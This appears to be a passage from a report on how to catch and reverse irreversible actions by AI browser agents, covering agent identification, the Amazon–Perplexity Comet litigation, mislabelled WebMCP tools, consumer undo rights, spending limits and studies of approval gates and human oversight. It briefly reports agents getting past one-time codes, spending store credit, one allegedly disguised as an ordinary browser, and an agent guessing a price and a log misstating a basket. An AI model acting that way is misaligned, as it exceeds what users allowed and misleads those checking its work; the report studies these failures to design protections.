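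Signing works best when a company runs the browser on its own machines. If the agent works in the user's browser, either the private key would have to be on the user's computer, where someone could copy it, or the company would have to sign each request remotely. The user and the agent may also take turns on the same page, with the agent choosing the restaurant and the user pressing "Reserve", or the other way round. A signature would have to distinguish their clicks to show who took the commit step.

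WebMCP helps here, largely as a side effect. When an agent submits a form through it, the page receives an event marked `agentInvoked`, which its script can report to the server. This shows that an agent submitted the form, even in the user's own browser, but not which company's agent it was. It also works only for agents that submit the form through WebMCP. At another meeting of the W3C group, on 20 August, Yoav Weiss noted that developers want to know which agents their users have so that they can test with them. According to W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026), he suggested something like the text browsers use to identify themselves, and the members left the idea for further discussion.

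### Amazon's attempt to exclude Perplexity's agent

A website that recognises an agent can protect the agent's user or refuse to serve the agent. Amazon wanted to refuse Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, whose agent can log in to a customer's Amazon account and place orders. In November 2025 Amazon demanded that Perplexity stop this. According to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*, Amazon claims that the two companies had agreed to pause such shopping in 2024, and that Perplexity then resumed it and disguised Comet's agent as an ordinary Chrome browser.

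Amazon sued Perplexity the same month, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. Amazon accused Perplexity of covertly entering private customer accounts, creating security risks and ignoring repeated requests to stop. Perplexity replied that people have a right to choose their own AI, and that Amazon wanted to block Comet because agents "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising.

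Both sides have a reasonable point. A shop that doesn't know an agent is ordering can't offer that agent a clearer preview or a longer undo period. But Amazon earns money from advertising to shoppers, so it has a commercial reason to exclude agents, apart from any concern about mistakes. Perplexity also has a commercial interest in keeping access to Amazon's shop.

In March 2026 a federal judge in California temporarily barred Perplexity's agent, Comet, from Amazon, finding "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals overturned the ban on 4 August. To win under the act, Amazon would have to show, among other things, that Perplexity intentionally accessed its computers without authorisation. The appeals court reasoned that Comet acts on Amazon only when a user directs it, so the user, not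 Perplexity, accessed Amazon's servers.

The court also considered the public interest, writing that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). Amazon then asked the full court to rehear the case and called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On 10 September the court left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The lawsuit can continue in the lower court.

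Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, goes too far in concluding that retailers and publishers now face agent traffic that no statute lets them bar. The ruling concerned a temporary ban under the federal law and a similar Californian one, and the lower court hasn't decided the case. The reported reasoning also doesn't oblige Amazon to serve Comet. Amazon can still try to block Comet by technical means, although this depends on telling it apart from an ordinary browser.

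The ruling also doesn't settle who pays when an agent orders the wrong thing. The court attributed access to the user under a hacking law, and a dispute about a mistaken purchase would raise different questions.

The case shows why agents may stay hard to recognise even if signing becomes easy. If websites use signatures to exclude agents, developers have a reason not to sign, and websites can't offer special protection to agents they don't recognise. A shop that wants agents' business could give developers a reason to sign by treating recognised agents better, for example by holding their orders for an hour in case of a mistake.

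### Sites that mislabel their tools

An agent using structured tools relies on the site's description of them, which may be wrong or dishonest. In the slides *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP* (2025), Victor Huang of Microsoft gives the example of a shop that offers a tool named `finalizeCart`, which could mean either reviewing the basket or paying for it. A user who only wanted to see the basket might end up with an order, and the shop and the agent's developer could each blame the other.

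A clear label can still be out of date. A restaurant might raise its no-show fee and update the terms page but forget to update the preview. InfoQ (2026) warns that if a refund tool follows an old refund policy, an agent can carry out the wrong action "cleanly". Search Engine Journal adds that the people who label the tools are often on the web or marketing team and don't have a security background.

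A dishonest site could use labels to steer agents. A gym that profits from forgotten memberships could mark its cancellation tool as consequential but leave the label off its sign-up tool. An agent that relied on the site's labeling would ask the user before cancelling a membership but not before buying one.

The team behind WebKit, the engine of Apple's Safari browser, opposes WebMCP partly for this reason. Its response, quoted in hidde.blog's *Agents and closing gaps with existing semantics*, cites the draft's admission that there is "no guarantee that a WebMCP tool's declared intent matches its actual behavior". WebKit engineer Mike Wyrzykowski argues that sites should instead improve their ordinary HTML and the labels that screen readers use, so that everyone benefits. Grigsby (2026) agrees in *Improvements to Web for AI Should Benefit All Users*.

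Better HTML would help people and unrecognised agents too, but it wouldn't solve the trust problem, because a site can mislabel a button as easily as a tool. HTML also has no standard way to mark a button's effect as irreversible, so WebKit's approach would need a new label. Farolino, who edits the WebMCP draft, says that Mozilla supports the scripted version, and that Microsoft and Google found that tools give users a far better experience than having an agent operate the page. But the two companies were judging their own proposal, and a better experience doesn't show that agents make fewer irreversible mistakes.

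To reduce the danger, a harness should let a site's labels add questions for the user but not remove them, unless there are other grounds for trusting the site. An unnecessary question about a harmless tool takes the user half a minute, but the user may lose money if the harness relies on a label that wrongly marks a payment tool as read-only. This rule wouldn't stop the gym from making cancellation tiresome, but the harness would still ask the user before joining because of its own rule for payments.

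That is stricter than the usual advice. According to InfoQ, `readOnlyHint` helps an agent decide when it can safely skip confirmation, so a false label could lead it to take a harmful action without asking. Google's guide for agent developers also recommends using a second model to compare the user's request with the tool's name and inputs. This could catch an agent that chose the wrong tool, but not a site that gave the tool a false name.

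In a comment on a W3C security issue, Tom Jones calls for a separate layer that checks whether a tool's results match its declared intent. For an irreversible action, this check would come too late to protect the first user. It could still protect later users if the developer of an agent harness collected the results and stopped trusting sites whose tools had failed the check. That would work well for a large shop with thousands of agent visits a day, but a dentist with two a month might never appear in the data.

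Even a business that labels its actions honestly may benefit when users can't undo them. A restaurant that earns money from no-show fees has little reason to offer a longer free cancellation period, and a shop may prefer that customers don't have an hour to reconsider. Such businesses may give users more time to undo a mistake only if the law requires it.

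## The case for protections that work whoever is acting

Long before AI agents, people booked flights for the wrong month, deleted the wrong folder and ordered ten of something instead of one. Software companies, banks and legislators have built many protections against such errors. In some countries, for example, the law requires shops and airlines to give customers a way to undo a mistake. Most of these protections apply to what happened, such as a payment or a deletion, regardless of who clicked. They can therefore protect people when an agent makes the mistake, alongside the harness and the model, even on websites that nobody has redesigned.

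These protections may not work as well when an agent acts for the user. A person who places an order usually also reads the page, gets the confirmation email and remembers what they wanted. When an agent places the order, the agent reads the page, but the email may go unopened and only the user knows what they wanted.

### What services already do about human error

Many shops show a review page with the items, price and delivery address before the final button. When an agent is shopping, the model reads this page in the customer's place. It may read more carefully than a tired person would, so the page should help it catch slips such as a date picker that jumped to the wrong month. The page helps much less when the agent has misunderstood the request. The clinic patient's agent had taken her request to mean the specialist, so a page headed "Specialist, Thursday" would have matched what it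 was trying to do.

A recycle bin lets users undo a mistaken deletion, whether a person or an agent made it. When somebody deletes a file, the service typically keeps the data, marks the file as deleted and hides it. Restoring the file removes the mark. Eventually the service erases the data for good. The bin holds only deleted files, so if an agent overwrites a spreadsheet, the user needs an earlier saved version instead. An agent told to free up storage might also empty the bin.

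Gmail's 30-second delay is too short to help a user who is asleep while the agent works, but some programs allow longer delays. In the classic desktop version of Outlook, a user can set a rule that holds every outgoing message for up to two hours, including those an agent sends through that program.

Some services have a person check a request before it takes effect, as the Philadelphia police normally do with tips. If plans show a house without a door, a permit officer may bypass the agent and phone the applicant directly. Staff are good at noticing requests that make no sense, but much worse at noticing sensible ones that the customer didn't intend. Patients cancel specialist appointments every day, so a clinic receptionist would have had no reason to question this cancellation.

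A one-time code is weak protection if the agent can read it, as Instinct could. Sending the code to a phone that the agent can't read at least involves the user, but the code doesn't show her what she is approving. European payment rules address this by requiring the bank to show the amount and the payee for most online payments that need the customer's approval. The approval is valid only for that amount and payee, so an approval of £60 for a shoe shop can't be used for £600 or for another shop. This works without the bank knowing whether the user or an agent filled the basket.

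### Limits set by banks and administrators

A user can also limit the damage without any help from the website. Many banks and payment companies offer virtual cards, which are card numbers with their own spending limits. Suppose a user wants £60 shoes and gives her agent a virtual card with a limit of £70:

1. The agent enters the card number at the checkout and presses "Pay".
2. The shop's payment company sends the amount and the shop's identity to the bank that issued the card.
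3. The bank checks the amount against the limit. Some cards also work at only one shop or for only one payment.
4. The bank approves or declines the payment, and the shop completes the order only if the bank approves.

The bank does the check, so it works even if the model misreads the page and the harness misses the error. The payment fails if the agent orders ten pairs of shoes, but it goes through if the agent orders one pair in the wrong size, because the bank receives the amount but not the size. The cap also limits only what the card pays, so a customer may still owe a restaurant's £100 no-show fee after the bank declines it. A card limit would not have stopped Instinct from spending store credit.

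Inside companies, an administrator can similarly limit what an agent does through its account rights. Accounting programs often let the administrator choose who can draft an entry and who can post it, because companies have always needed to limit what trainees can do. The administrator can give the agent its own account with a trainee's rights. If the agent clicks "Post", the program blocks the entry or sends it to a colleague for approval. Nobody has to teach the model accounting or write a harness rule for that button, so limited accounts are especially useful for old, specialised programs that no one will redesign for agents.

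Permissions require an administrator to set them correctly, and many small firms give everybody full access. Consumer websites seldom offer a second account with fewer permissions.

Card disputes cover less than people may expect. The cardholder complains to the bank that issued the card, the bank may return the money provisionally, and the shop can reply with evidence. The usual grounds include fraud, goods that never arrived and goods that don't match their description. None of these applies if a user's own agent orders shoes in the wrong size and they arrive as described.

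US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use, so the user could argue that she never authorised the payment. But the limit doesn't cover use by someone the cardholder gave authority to, and giving an agent a card looks a lot like lending it to a friend. Courts have not settled how to treat an agent that had permission to buy shoes but bought the wrong ones.

### Correcting an order before it goes through

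Some protections are compulsory. Article 11(2) of the European Union's E-Commerce Directive, *Directive 2000/31/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2000), requires online sellers to give customers "appropriate, effective and accessible technical means" of finding and correcting input errors before they order. Sellers often do this with a review page that has an "Edit" button. Only businesses dealing with each other can agree to waive the rule.

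Article 10 may be even more useful to an agent. It requires the seller to explain clearly, before the buyer orders, which technical steps lead to a contract. A notice such as "Pressing 'Order' completes your purchase" would remove the kind of doubt that led Claude Haiku 4.5 to submit forms expecting another page.

These duties don't depend on who fills in the form, though the wording of Article 11(2) leaves some doubt. It requires a means that allows the customer to correct errors, and a customer could argue that a page only her agent read gave her no such chance. In *EU Consumer Law and Automated Decision-Making (ADM)* (2023), the European Law Institute, an independent law-reform body, proposes extending the article to means that allow the customer "or a digital assistant deployed by them" to correct errors. A page that only the agent reads would then be enough, which would settle the point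 mostly in the seller's favour.

The article doesn't give the customer a right to cancel after ordering, and the directive leaves penalties to each member state. The article also excludes contracts made entirely by email or similar individual messages, so it probably wouldn't have covered the chat in which Muse accepted Usman's offer, even in Europe. The directive excludes taxation, so it doesn't help someone whose agent files a wrong tax return.

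### Fourteen days to withdraw

The EU's right of withdrawal is stronger because it applies after the purchase is made. A consumer who buys something online generally has 14 days to cancel, counted from delivery for goods. She doesn't have to give a reason, so the shop has no grounds for asking whether she, her child or her AI agent placed the order.

Consumers who wanted to withdraw from an online contract used to have to look for forms, write emails or work through customer support, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU consumer protection law update*. Since 19 June 2026, online shops have had to provide a withdrawal function that is easy to find and works where the customer made the contract, according to ECC Finland's *Requirement for online stores to offer a statutory withdrawal function*. It has two stages, a request and a confirmation, as Heywood explains in *EU withdrawal buttons required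 for consumer online contracts from June 19 2026*. Sellers outside the EU that target EU consumers also have to comply. The rollout has been uneven, and Lexgo's *New mandatory withdrawal button for B2C webshops* reports that Belgium had not yet put the directive behind the requirement into national law.

Legislators designed this function for people, but it also gives agents and their users a fairly standard undo button on a huge number of websites. The European Law Institute had proposed also requiring sellers to make sure that a consumer's digital assistant can use it.

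An agent can also press an undo button by mistake. If it picks the wrong order from a list, it may withdraw from a purchase the user wanted, and the item may be out of stock by the time she notices. DIGITALEUROPE (2023), a trade association for technology companies, objected that bots could make illegitimate withdrawals if sellers weren't allowed to ask for a login or a one-time password. It was concerned about abuse, but mistakes raise the same trade-off, since each extra check makes a wrong withdrawal less likely but also makes a needed one harder.

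The right excludes perishable goods, made-to-order goods and certain hotel bookings, according to Mondaq, and it doesn't cover passenger flights either. In many of these cases the seller would struggle to resell what was ordered. If an agent orders a ring engraved with the wrong name, for example, neither the buyer nor the jeweller can easily undo the mistake.

### Mistaken orders under US state law

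The United States has no general 14-day right for online purchases. It does have a narrower rule on errors in the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act*, a model law that the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws (1999) drafted and nearly every state has adopted. Under section 10(2), an individual who makes an error while dealing with a seller's automated system can escape the result if the system gave no opportunity to prevent or correct it. On learning of the error, the individual must also meet three conditions:

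- promptly tell the seller about the error and that they didn't intend to be bound
- take reasonable steps to return the goods, or destroy them if the seller says so
- not have used the goods or gained any other benefit from them

The duty to act promptly begins when the buyer learns of the error, so someone who discovers an agent's order after three weeks may still be in time if the parcel is unopened. The seller can't exclude this rule in its terms and conditions. But the rule doesn't apply if the site has a confirmation screen, because the screen gives the buyer a chance to correct the order. The rule therefore matters mostly on crudely built sites, which may also be where agents are most likely to misjudge what a button does.

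It is unsettled whether section 10(2) covers a mistake by the buyer's own agent. The buyer can argue that the agent is her tool and its error is therefore hers, since the commissioners' official comments treat the acts of a person's electronic agent as that person's acts. The seller can point to another comment, which limits section 10(2) to human error and leaves a "system error" to other rules, including the general law of mistake. The commissioners were probably thinking of errors by the seller's system, but they didn't restrict the comment to those. They also foresaw that software might one day learn and act autonomously, and expected courts to interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly.

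Section 10(1) could be more useful to a business, because it covers both human and machine errors. If two parties have agreed on a procedure for detecting errors and only one follows it, that party can avoid the effect of an error that the other would have detected by following it too. Suppose a café agrees to keep a manager available by phone, and its supplier agrees to call her to check any order above 500 cups. The café's agent orders 1,000 cups instead of 100, and the supplier ships them without calling. The café should then be able to avoid the order, although neither party had planned for AI agents.

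### A day to cancel a flight

In the US, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Customer Service Plan* requires an airline to either hold a reservation at the quoted fare without payment for at least 24 hours or let the customer cancel it without penalty within that time. The rule covers reservations made a week or more before departure and contains nothing about who or what makes them.

The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Buying a Ticket* gives a wrong date and a misspelt name as examples of why someone might want a refund or a change. Agents could easily make either mistake. If an agent books a flight to the wrong city at 11 pm, its user can read the summary at breakfast and still have most of the day to cancel.

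The airline chooses whether to offer a free hold or free cancellation. If it offers only the hold, an agent that pays immediately may leave its user unable to cancel for free, so the agent would do better to place the hold and let the user pay. The rule applies to airlines, so a booking through a separate travel website may not be covered. An agent that uses the airline's own site and the user's account probably doesn't count as a travel company, but the regulation doesn't address this.

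### Who answers for the agent's mistake

For most of these rights, the outcome depends partly on whether the law treats the agent's act as the user's own. In its 2023 report, the European Law Institute attributes everything a digital assistant does to the consumer who uses it. This helps the consumer because the purchase remains a contract between a consumer and a business, so the right of withdrawal still applies. But she can't get out of a contract merely by showing that the agent chose the wrong item. The Institute leaves questions of mistake to national law.

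The institute later proposed an exception. Article 22 of its non-binding 2025 model rules limits attribution when an assistant departs from what one could reasonably expect, according to the European Law Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025). At that event, the law professor Sophia Tang questioned whether this would be fair to sellers. A shop could lose a sale even if the order looked ordinary and it had no way of knowing that it was a mistake.

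It is also hard to define a result that nobody expected. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)*, found no common definition and drafted three that companies could put in their contracts. Suppose a company tells its agent to buy 100 chairs from a supplier, under a contract that allows automated furniture orders of any size, and the agent buys 1,000. The three definitions could give three answers:

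| An outcome is unexpected if it | 1,000 chairs instead of 100 |
|---|---|
| Falls outside the uses that the contract allows | Expected, because the contract allows furniture orders of any size |
| Is something the parties couldn't reasonably have expected | Arguable, since both companies know that agents sometimes make mistakes |
| Departs from the limits or goals that the user set | Unexpected, because the buyer set a goal of 100 |

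The buyer would prefer the last definition and the supplier would probably prefer the first. Consumers rarely negotiate such terms, so they will depend on what legislators and courts decide. The two drafters expect legislation to take time.

### Four mistakes and who can reverse them

The table below assumes that a consumer in the EU buys ordinary goods from an online shop, and that the flight falls under the US rule and is booked directly with the airline at least a week before departure.

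| Action | Who can reverse it | By when | At whose cost | If the user's agent made the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail purchase | The customer, by withdrawing | Within 14 days of delivery | The shop refunds the price and standard delivery; the customer usually pays to return the goods | The right should still apply, because the customer needs no reason |
| Flight booking | The customer, if the airline offers free cancellation | Within 24 hours of booking | The airline | The rule makes no distinction, though it doesn't mention agents |
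| Disclosed address | Nobody, once someone has read it | No deadline helps | The user and anyone who lives with them | The loss is the same |
| Government filing | The agency, or the applicant by filing a correction | Depends on the agency | The applicant and the agency's staff | Usually unsettled; the applicant may have to answer for a false statement |

Once an address has been disclosed, the user can at best limit its further use. A person in Europe can ask a company to erase personal data, but that right doesn't normally apply to a private buyer who wrote down where to collect a keyboard. Even a company that deletes the address can't recall copies that other people have made. The useful protections all come before disclosure, such as leaving the street address out of a selling profile and naming a public meeting place. They work whether an agent or the seller writes the messages.

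Government filings vary in how easily mistakes can be corrected. A British taxpayer can usually amend a tax return for 12 months after the filing deadline, while a visa applicant may have to explain an incorrect answer to an official who has already read it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act includes "governmental affairs" in its definition of a transaction, so section 10 might help someone who makes a mistake on a state agency's form that has no review page, but it wouldn't normally govern a federal agency. If the original stays on file after a correction, the applicant has fixed the mistake's legal effect but may still be under suspicion because of it.

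### When agents pass the checks and shops pay for the refunds

One objection to relying on these protections is that many of them were only ever obstacles. An extra "Are you sure?" page gives a person time to reconsider, but an agent can click through it in a second. Instinct got past a login code just as easily. As agents get better at using software, they will get past more barriers that depend on effort or attention.

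This objection holds for those barriers, but not for a bank's spending limit or an accounting program's refusal to post an entry. A more capable agent may read a page better, but its card has the same limit. A delay enforced by a server lasts as long for an agent as for a person. These protections weaken mostly when users give the agent more access. Someone who connects her text messages so that the agent can track a delivery also gives it the login codes she receives by text. If she lets it into her banking app, it may be able to raise the card limit.

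The other objection is that refunds move the cost of a mistake without removing it. Suppose a shop with free returns loses £14 on each returned £60 pair of shoes, after postage, inspection and repackaging. If agents order the wrong shoes 5 per cent of the time, the shop loses an average of 70p on every order they place. It will probably recover this by raising prices, including for customers who do their own shopping.

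Counting the shop's loss also changes when a harness should interrupt the user. In the earlier example, the harness could order shoes with free returns without asking, because a mistake would cost the user only £4. Adding the shop's £14 raises the expected loss to 5 per cent of £18, or £0.90, which is more than the £0.50 cost of a question, so the harness should ask. A developer that considers only its own users has no reason to make the harness ask here, and generous refund rights make it even less likely to, because they keep the user's loss small.

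Shops could respond by charging for returns or trying to keep agents out, as Amazon did with Comet. The agent's supplier could instead pay for some of the mistakes. In its 2023 report, the European Law Institute notes that a consumer has a separate contract with that supplier and may be able to claim under it when the assistant performs badly. This would put part of the cost on the company that can reduce errors on every website, whereas a shoe shop can do little about someone else's agent. At the 2025 webinar, however, Tang warned that some proposed liability rules might overburden suppliers and discourage innovation. Compensating the consumer also doesn't automatically repay the shop, which would need its own claim against the supplier or an agreement with it.

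## How reliably software and users catch an irreversible step

Refunds and spending limits can't retrieve a disclosed address or remove a false statement from a government file. For such actions, an approval gate may be the last protection, and it can fail in two ways. The software may not recognise that a click is irreversible, or the user may approve a mistake. Let r be the share of irreversible clicks that the software recognises, and d the share of mistakes that users notice when the gate asks them. The gate then stops about

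r × d

of the irreversible mistakes. If r and d are both 80 per cent, it stops 64 per cent. This assumes that the software recognises mistaken clicks as often as intended ones.

### Grading clicks on 193 websites

The most direct test of recognition comes from Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *WebGuard*. They collected 4,939 actions from 193 real websites, 15 of them little visited. Trained annotators each took a website and had up to an hour to find every action that would change something. They started at the homepage, filled in any forms they needed to reach later buttons, and gave each action one of three grades:

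- **Safe:** no lasting effect, such as following a link or typing a review without posting it
- **Low risk:** a minor, reversible effect on the user alone, such as logging out or putting an item in a basket
- **High risk:** a significant or irreversible effect, possibly on other people or with legal or financial consequences, such as sending an email, deleting an account or booking a test drive

The annotators carried out an action only when they couldn't otherwise tell what it would do, and they could then change its grade. Three reviewers checked the results.

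An action that WebGuard grades as high risk isn't always irreversible. Booking a test drive is high risk, for example, but the customer can usually cancel it. The grade also doesn't depend on what the user wants, so sending an email is high risk whether it goes to the right person or the wrong one. WebGuard therefore tests whether software recognises a consequential step, and someone must judge separately whether that step is a mistake.

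Zheng and colleagues tested several general models by giving them, for each action, the page, the proposed click and the definitions of the grades. The page was either a screenshot with a box around the button or a text description of its structure. They also trained small open models on 1,982 of the graded actions and tested them on the rest, which they divided into four groups by how unfamiliar the websites were. For the "new kinds of site" group, they kept all social and entertainment websites out of the training data.

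The table shows the share of high-risk actions that each model graded as high risk (recall). Ranges span the results for the two page formats.

| | Little-visited sites | New kinds of site | New sites of familiar kinds | New actions on familiar sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions tested, all grades | 143 | 1,669 | 650 | 495 |
| GPT-4o | 24–44% | 39–41% | 48–55% | 41–42% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40–48% | 38–41% | 51–59% | 46–47% |
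| o3 | 26–31% | 32–39% | 47–51% | 41–43% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64% | 56–66% | 69–80% | 65–78% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, before training | 14% | 22% | 21% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, after training | 86% | 67% | 90% | 83% |

Most of the general models missed about half or more of the high-risk actions. Their accuracy across all three grades ranged from 39 to 69 per cent, compared with 75 to 88 per cent for the trained Qwen model. GPT-4o-mini seems better at spotting high-risk actions, but in one test it correctly graded only 6.5 per cent of the low-risk ones. It probably graded many of those as high risk too. If so, a gate that used it would request confirmation for nearly every action.

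The general models in this test are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The effect of training is more informative. After training on fewer than 2,000 examples, a small model with 7 billion parameters recognised most high-risk actions, having missed most of them before. A trained 3-billion-parameter model matched or exceeded the larger model's recall in every group, though its overall accuracy was lower. A model of that size is probably small enough to run before every click.

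The result for little-visited sites is encouraging, but it rests on few cases. The recall figures for that group mostly differ by multiples of two percentage points, which suggests it contains about 50 high-risk actions. The trained 7-billion-parameter model would then have caught 43 of them, and with so small a sample its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 74 to 93 per cent.

Recall fell most on new kinds of site, where the trained model caught 67 per cent of the high-risk actions. A small shop's website works much like other shops' sites, but a permit office's website or an old ledger program may be unlike anything in the training data, so 67 per cent is probably a better estimate for them than 86. Zheng and colleagues consider even 95 per cent too low for financial or legal actions, because the guard would miss one in 20.

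The errors they describe in detail are false alarms. In a US passport application, a model assigned some risk to ticking a box to acknowledge the privacy terms, although nothing happens until the applicant submits the form. On another site, it rated a "Checkout" button as high risk, but clicking it only opened the next page. Claude Haiku 4.5 made the opposite error with the forms it submitted.

### How many warnings would be right

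Zheng and colleagues don't report how often their trained models raised false alarms. That rate matters a great deal in everyday use, because an agent's ordinary clicks are mostly searches, links and menus. High-risk actions make up about 22 per cent of those in WebGuard because the annotators looked for actions that would change something.

Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent makes 1,000 clicks, of which 20 are irreversible. Its gate stops 80 per cent of the irreversible clicks and 5 per cent of the others.

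| | Irreversible clicks | Other clicks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate asks the user | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| Gate lets the click through | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 65 warnings, or about a quarter, concern an irreversible click. A false-alarm rate of 5 per cent sounds low, but it applies to 980 clicks, while the recall of 80 per cent applies to only 20. In general, if b is the share of clicks that are irreversible and f is the false-alarm rate, the share of warnings that are right is

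r × b ÷ (r × b + f × (1 − b))

WebOperator's advance warnings were also wrong more often than right.

A developer can usually raise recall by setting the gate to flag more clicks, but this also produces more false alarms. If recall rises to 95 per cent and the false-alarm rate to 15 per cent, the gate misses one irreversible click instead of four, but it triggers 166 questions, only 11 per cent of which concern an irreversible click. If the developer instead finds a way to cut the false-alarm rate to 1 per cent at the original recall, the gate triggers about 26 questions, and 62 per cent of them concern an irreversible click.

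Even when a warning correctly flags an irreversible step, the user usually wants that step. If the agent is wrong about one irreversible click in ten, two of the 20 irreversible clicks are mistakes, and the original gate catches 1.6 of them on average. Only about one warning in 40 is then about a mistake. A user who approved everything without reading would be right about 39 times out of 40, so people may well learn to do that.

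### Correcting the page before the click

A guard that judges only the click can also miss a problem elsewhere on the page. For example, a user asks an agent to buy a laptop, and the agent correctly presses "Checkout", but the shop has added a warranty to the basket. Yang, Cheng and Xie (2026), in *Before Acting, Change the State*, describe a system for such cases called Veer, which works between the agent and the website:

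1. Veer lists what the user authorised, based only on the original request. Text on a website can't add to this list.
2. When the agent proposes an action, a model predicts what it would cause, given the page's current settings and what happened on earlier pages.
3. If the user didn't authorise part of that outcome, Veer works out which setting is responsible, what it should be, and what it must leave alone, such as the laptop in the basket.
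4. It plans all the corrections before making any of them. Some depend on each other, as when a site requires the user to switch off two options and then press "Save".
5. It makes the corrections one at a time and checks the page after each. If the result differs from the plan, it makes a new plan.
6. It returns control to the agent. If it can't correct the page, it doesn't let the original action through.

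In one test, an agent asked to find the date of a user's last flu shot was about to accept broad sharing of health data, which the task didn't require. Veer removed the consent, and the agent then found the date. Shared health data is as hard to take back as Robb's address, so Veer is relevant here, although it was designed for deceptive pages and wasn't tested on irreversible steps as such.

Yang and colleagues used 471 test cases on controlled websites. The 156 cases from the TrickyArena set cover shopping, news, streaming and health sites, and contain one or more deceptive features, such as a preselected option. The other 315, from the WebDecept set, combine 45 shopping tasks with seven kinds of deception. In the main tests, both the agent and Veer used GPT-5.6-Luna.

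| | Unwanted outcome, without Veer | Unwanted outcome, with Veer | Task done with no unwanted outcome, without Veer | Task done with no unwanted outcome, with Veer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrickyArena, one deceptive feature (88 cases) | 29.5% | 4.5% | 60.2% | 85.2% |
| TrickyArena, several features (68 cases) | 54.4% | 14.7% | 38.2% | 67.6% |
| WebDecept (315 cases) | 37.5% | 0.3% | 28.6% | 41.0% |

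Comparison with other recent guards suggests that predicting an action's consequences helps little unless the software also responds well. SafePred, another 2026 system, predicts the result of each action and tells the agent to replan if the result looks risky, but it barely changed the rate of unwanted outcomes in any of the three tests. VIGIL, which sends actions that fail its check back to the agent, cut the rate on WebDecept to 9.5 per cent, but the agent then finished only 10 per cent of its tasks. Yang and colleagues themselves adapted these systems to the tests, which may have put the systems at a disadvantage.

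When Veer blocked a bad action instead of correcting the page, the share of tasks done safely fell from 85 to 50 per cent on the cases with one deceptive feature. Correcting the page also means fewer questions for the user. An approval gate could remove the warranty without asking and ask only about the laptop, which would help reduce the number of warnings in the example above.

Three of Veer's four unwanted outcomes with a single deceptive feature came from the same confusing design on a news site, where every other system in the comparison also failed. The share of single-feature cases completed safely ranged from 68 to 85 per cent, depending on the agent and model. When a page had several deceptive features, 10 of 68 cases ended in an unwanted outcome. On WebDecept, the agent with Veer left 186 of 315 tasks unfinished. In 90 of those 186, the site swapped the checkout for a fake one or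 changed the price, and the test defines no safe way to finish such tasks. The agent completed 57 per cent of the 225 tasks without these changes.

Veer can act only on what the website shows, so it couldn't have accounted for the clinic's waiting list. It also bases permissions on the user's words, so the patient's ambiguous request would probably have counted as authorising the agent's choice. In that case, only the patient could have noticed the mistake.

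### How well people check a browser agent

People often miss an agent's mistakes even when checking is their only job. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The participants used or reviewed Magentic-UI, a browser agent that shows its plan, its steps and screenshots, and asks for approval before irreversible actions.

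In the first study, each participant supervised three tasks at once. The simplest, putting a pizza in a basket, went wrong in only one of nine completed attempts. The participant had added two side dishes and believed the agent's log, which listed three items, but the basket held two. A harder task was to compare the cost of annual aquarium passes with daily tickets for a family. The result was wrong in 10 of 12 attempts. In six of them the agent had guessed the child's ticket price because it couldn't find it. Three participants noticed the guess, but none of them got the right answer.

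The second study compared three ways of summarising an agent's work. Participants caught 39 per cent of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65 per cent with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, so the comparison is rough, but participants often said they had accepted a wrong answer because the process looked reasonable. So an approval question should probably describe the result and the agent's assumptions, such as "I assumed you meant the specialist", instead of listing the steps it took.

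The third study compared such a display, built into Magentic-UI, with the ordinary one. The 12 participants had about five minutes to judge each finished answer, and half of the answers were wrong. Overall accuracy was 77 per cent with the new display and 73 per cent with the old, a difference too small to mean much with so few people. Judging by the published averages, participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers (54 per cent) with each display. When they accepted a wrong answer, however, they were more confident with the new display, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6 with the old.

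These participants mostly judged finished answers, but at an approval gate the user has to judge a single click before it happens. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to this in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*. Their 22 participants each did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of Operator doing eight others. Each task contained one of 16 manipulative designs. Participants could pause the recording or skip the rest if they disagreed with the agent, and letting it play counted as approval.

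People who supervised the agent, Operator, avoided the manipulation more often than people working alone in 10 of the 16 designs, equally often in four and less often in two. With preselected options, 80 per cent of supervisors avoided the manipulation, compared with 33 per cent of people working alone. It's unclear how much the supervisors contributed, because Operator may have avoided some of the manipulations without them. Each percentage is also based on only about 11 people.

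Supervisors often stopped the task at the first sign of something odd, such as the agent failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. In real use, this would prevent irreversible mistakes but also stop a lot of correct work. Otherwise, they tended to accept the agent's choices without much thought. When the agent asked for confirmation, for example before placing an order, they almost always examined the action and confirmed it. That supports asking at the commit step instead of expecting people to watch the whole task. However, a high approval rate can't show whether the approvals were correct, since most of the agent's requests may have been fine.

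Watching the agent also narrowed what people looked at. One participant told Tang and colleagues, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Another accepted the agent's choice of rubbish bags, then looked at the shop again and realised they might be too small. Both cases support mentioning the physiotherapy appointment in the clinic gate's question.

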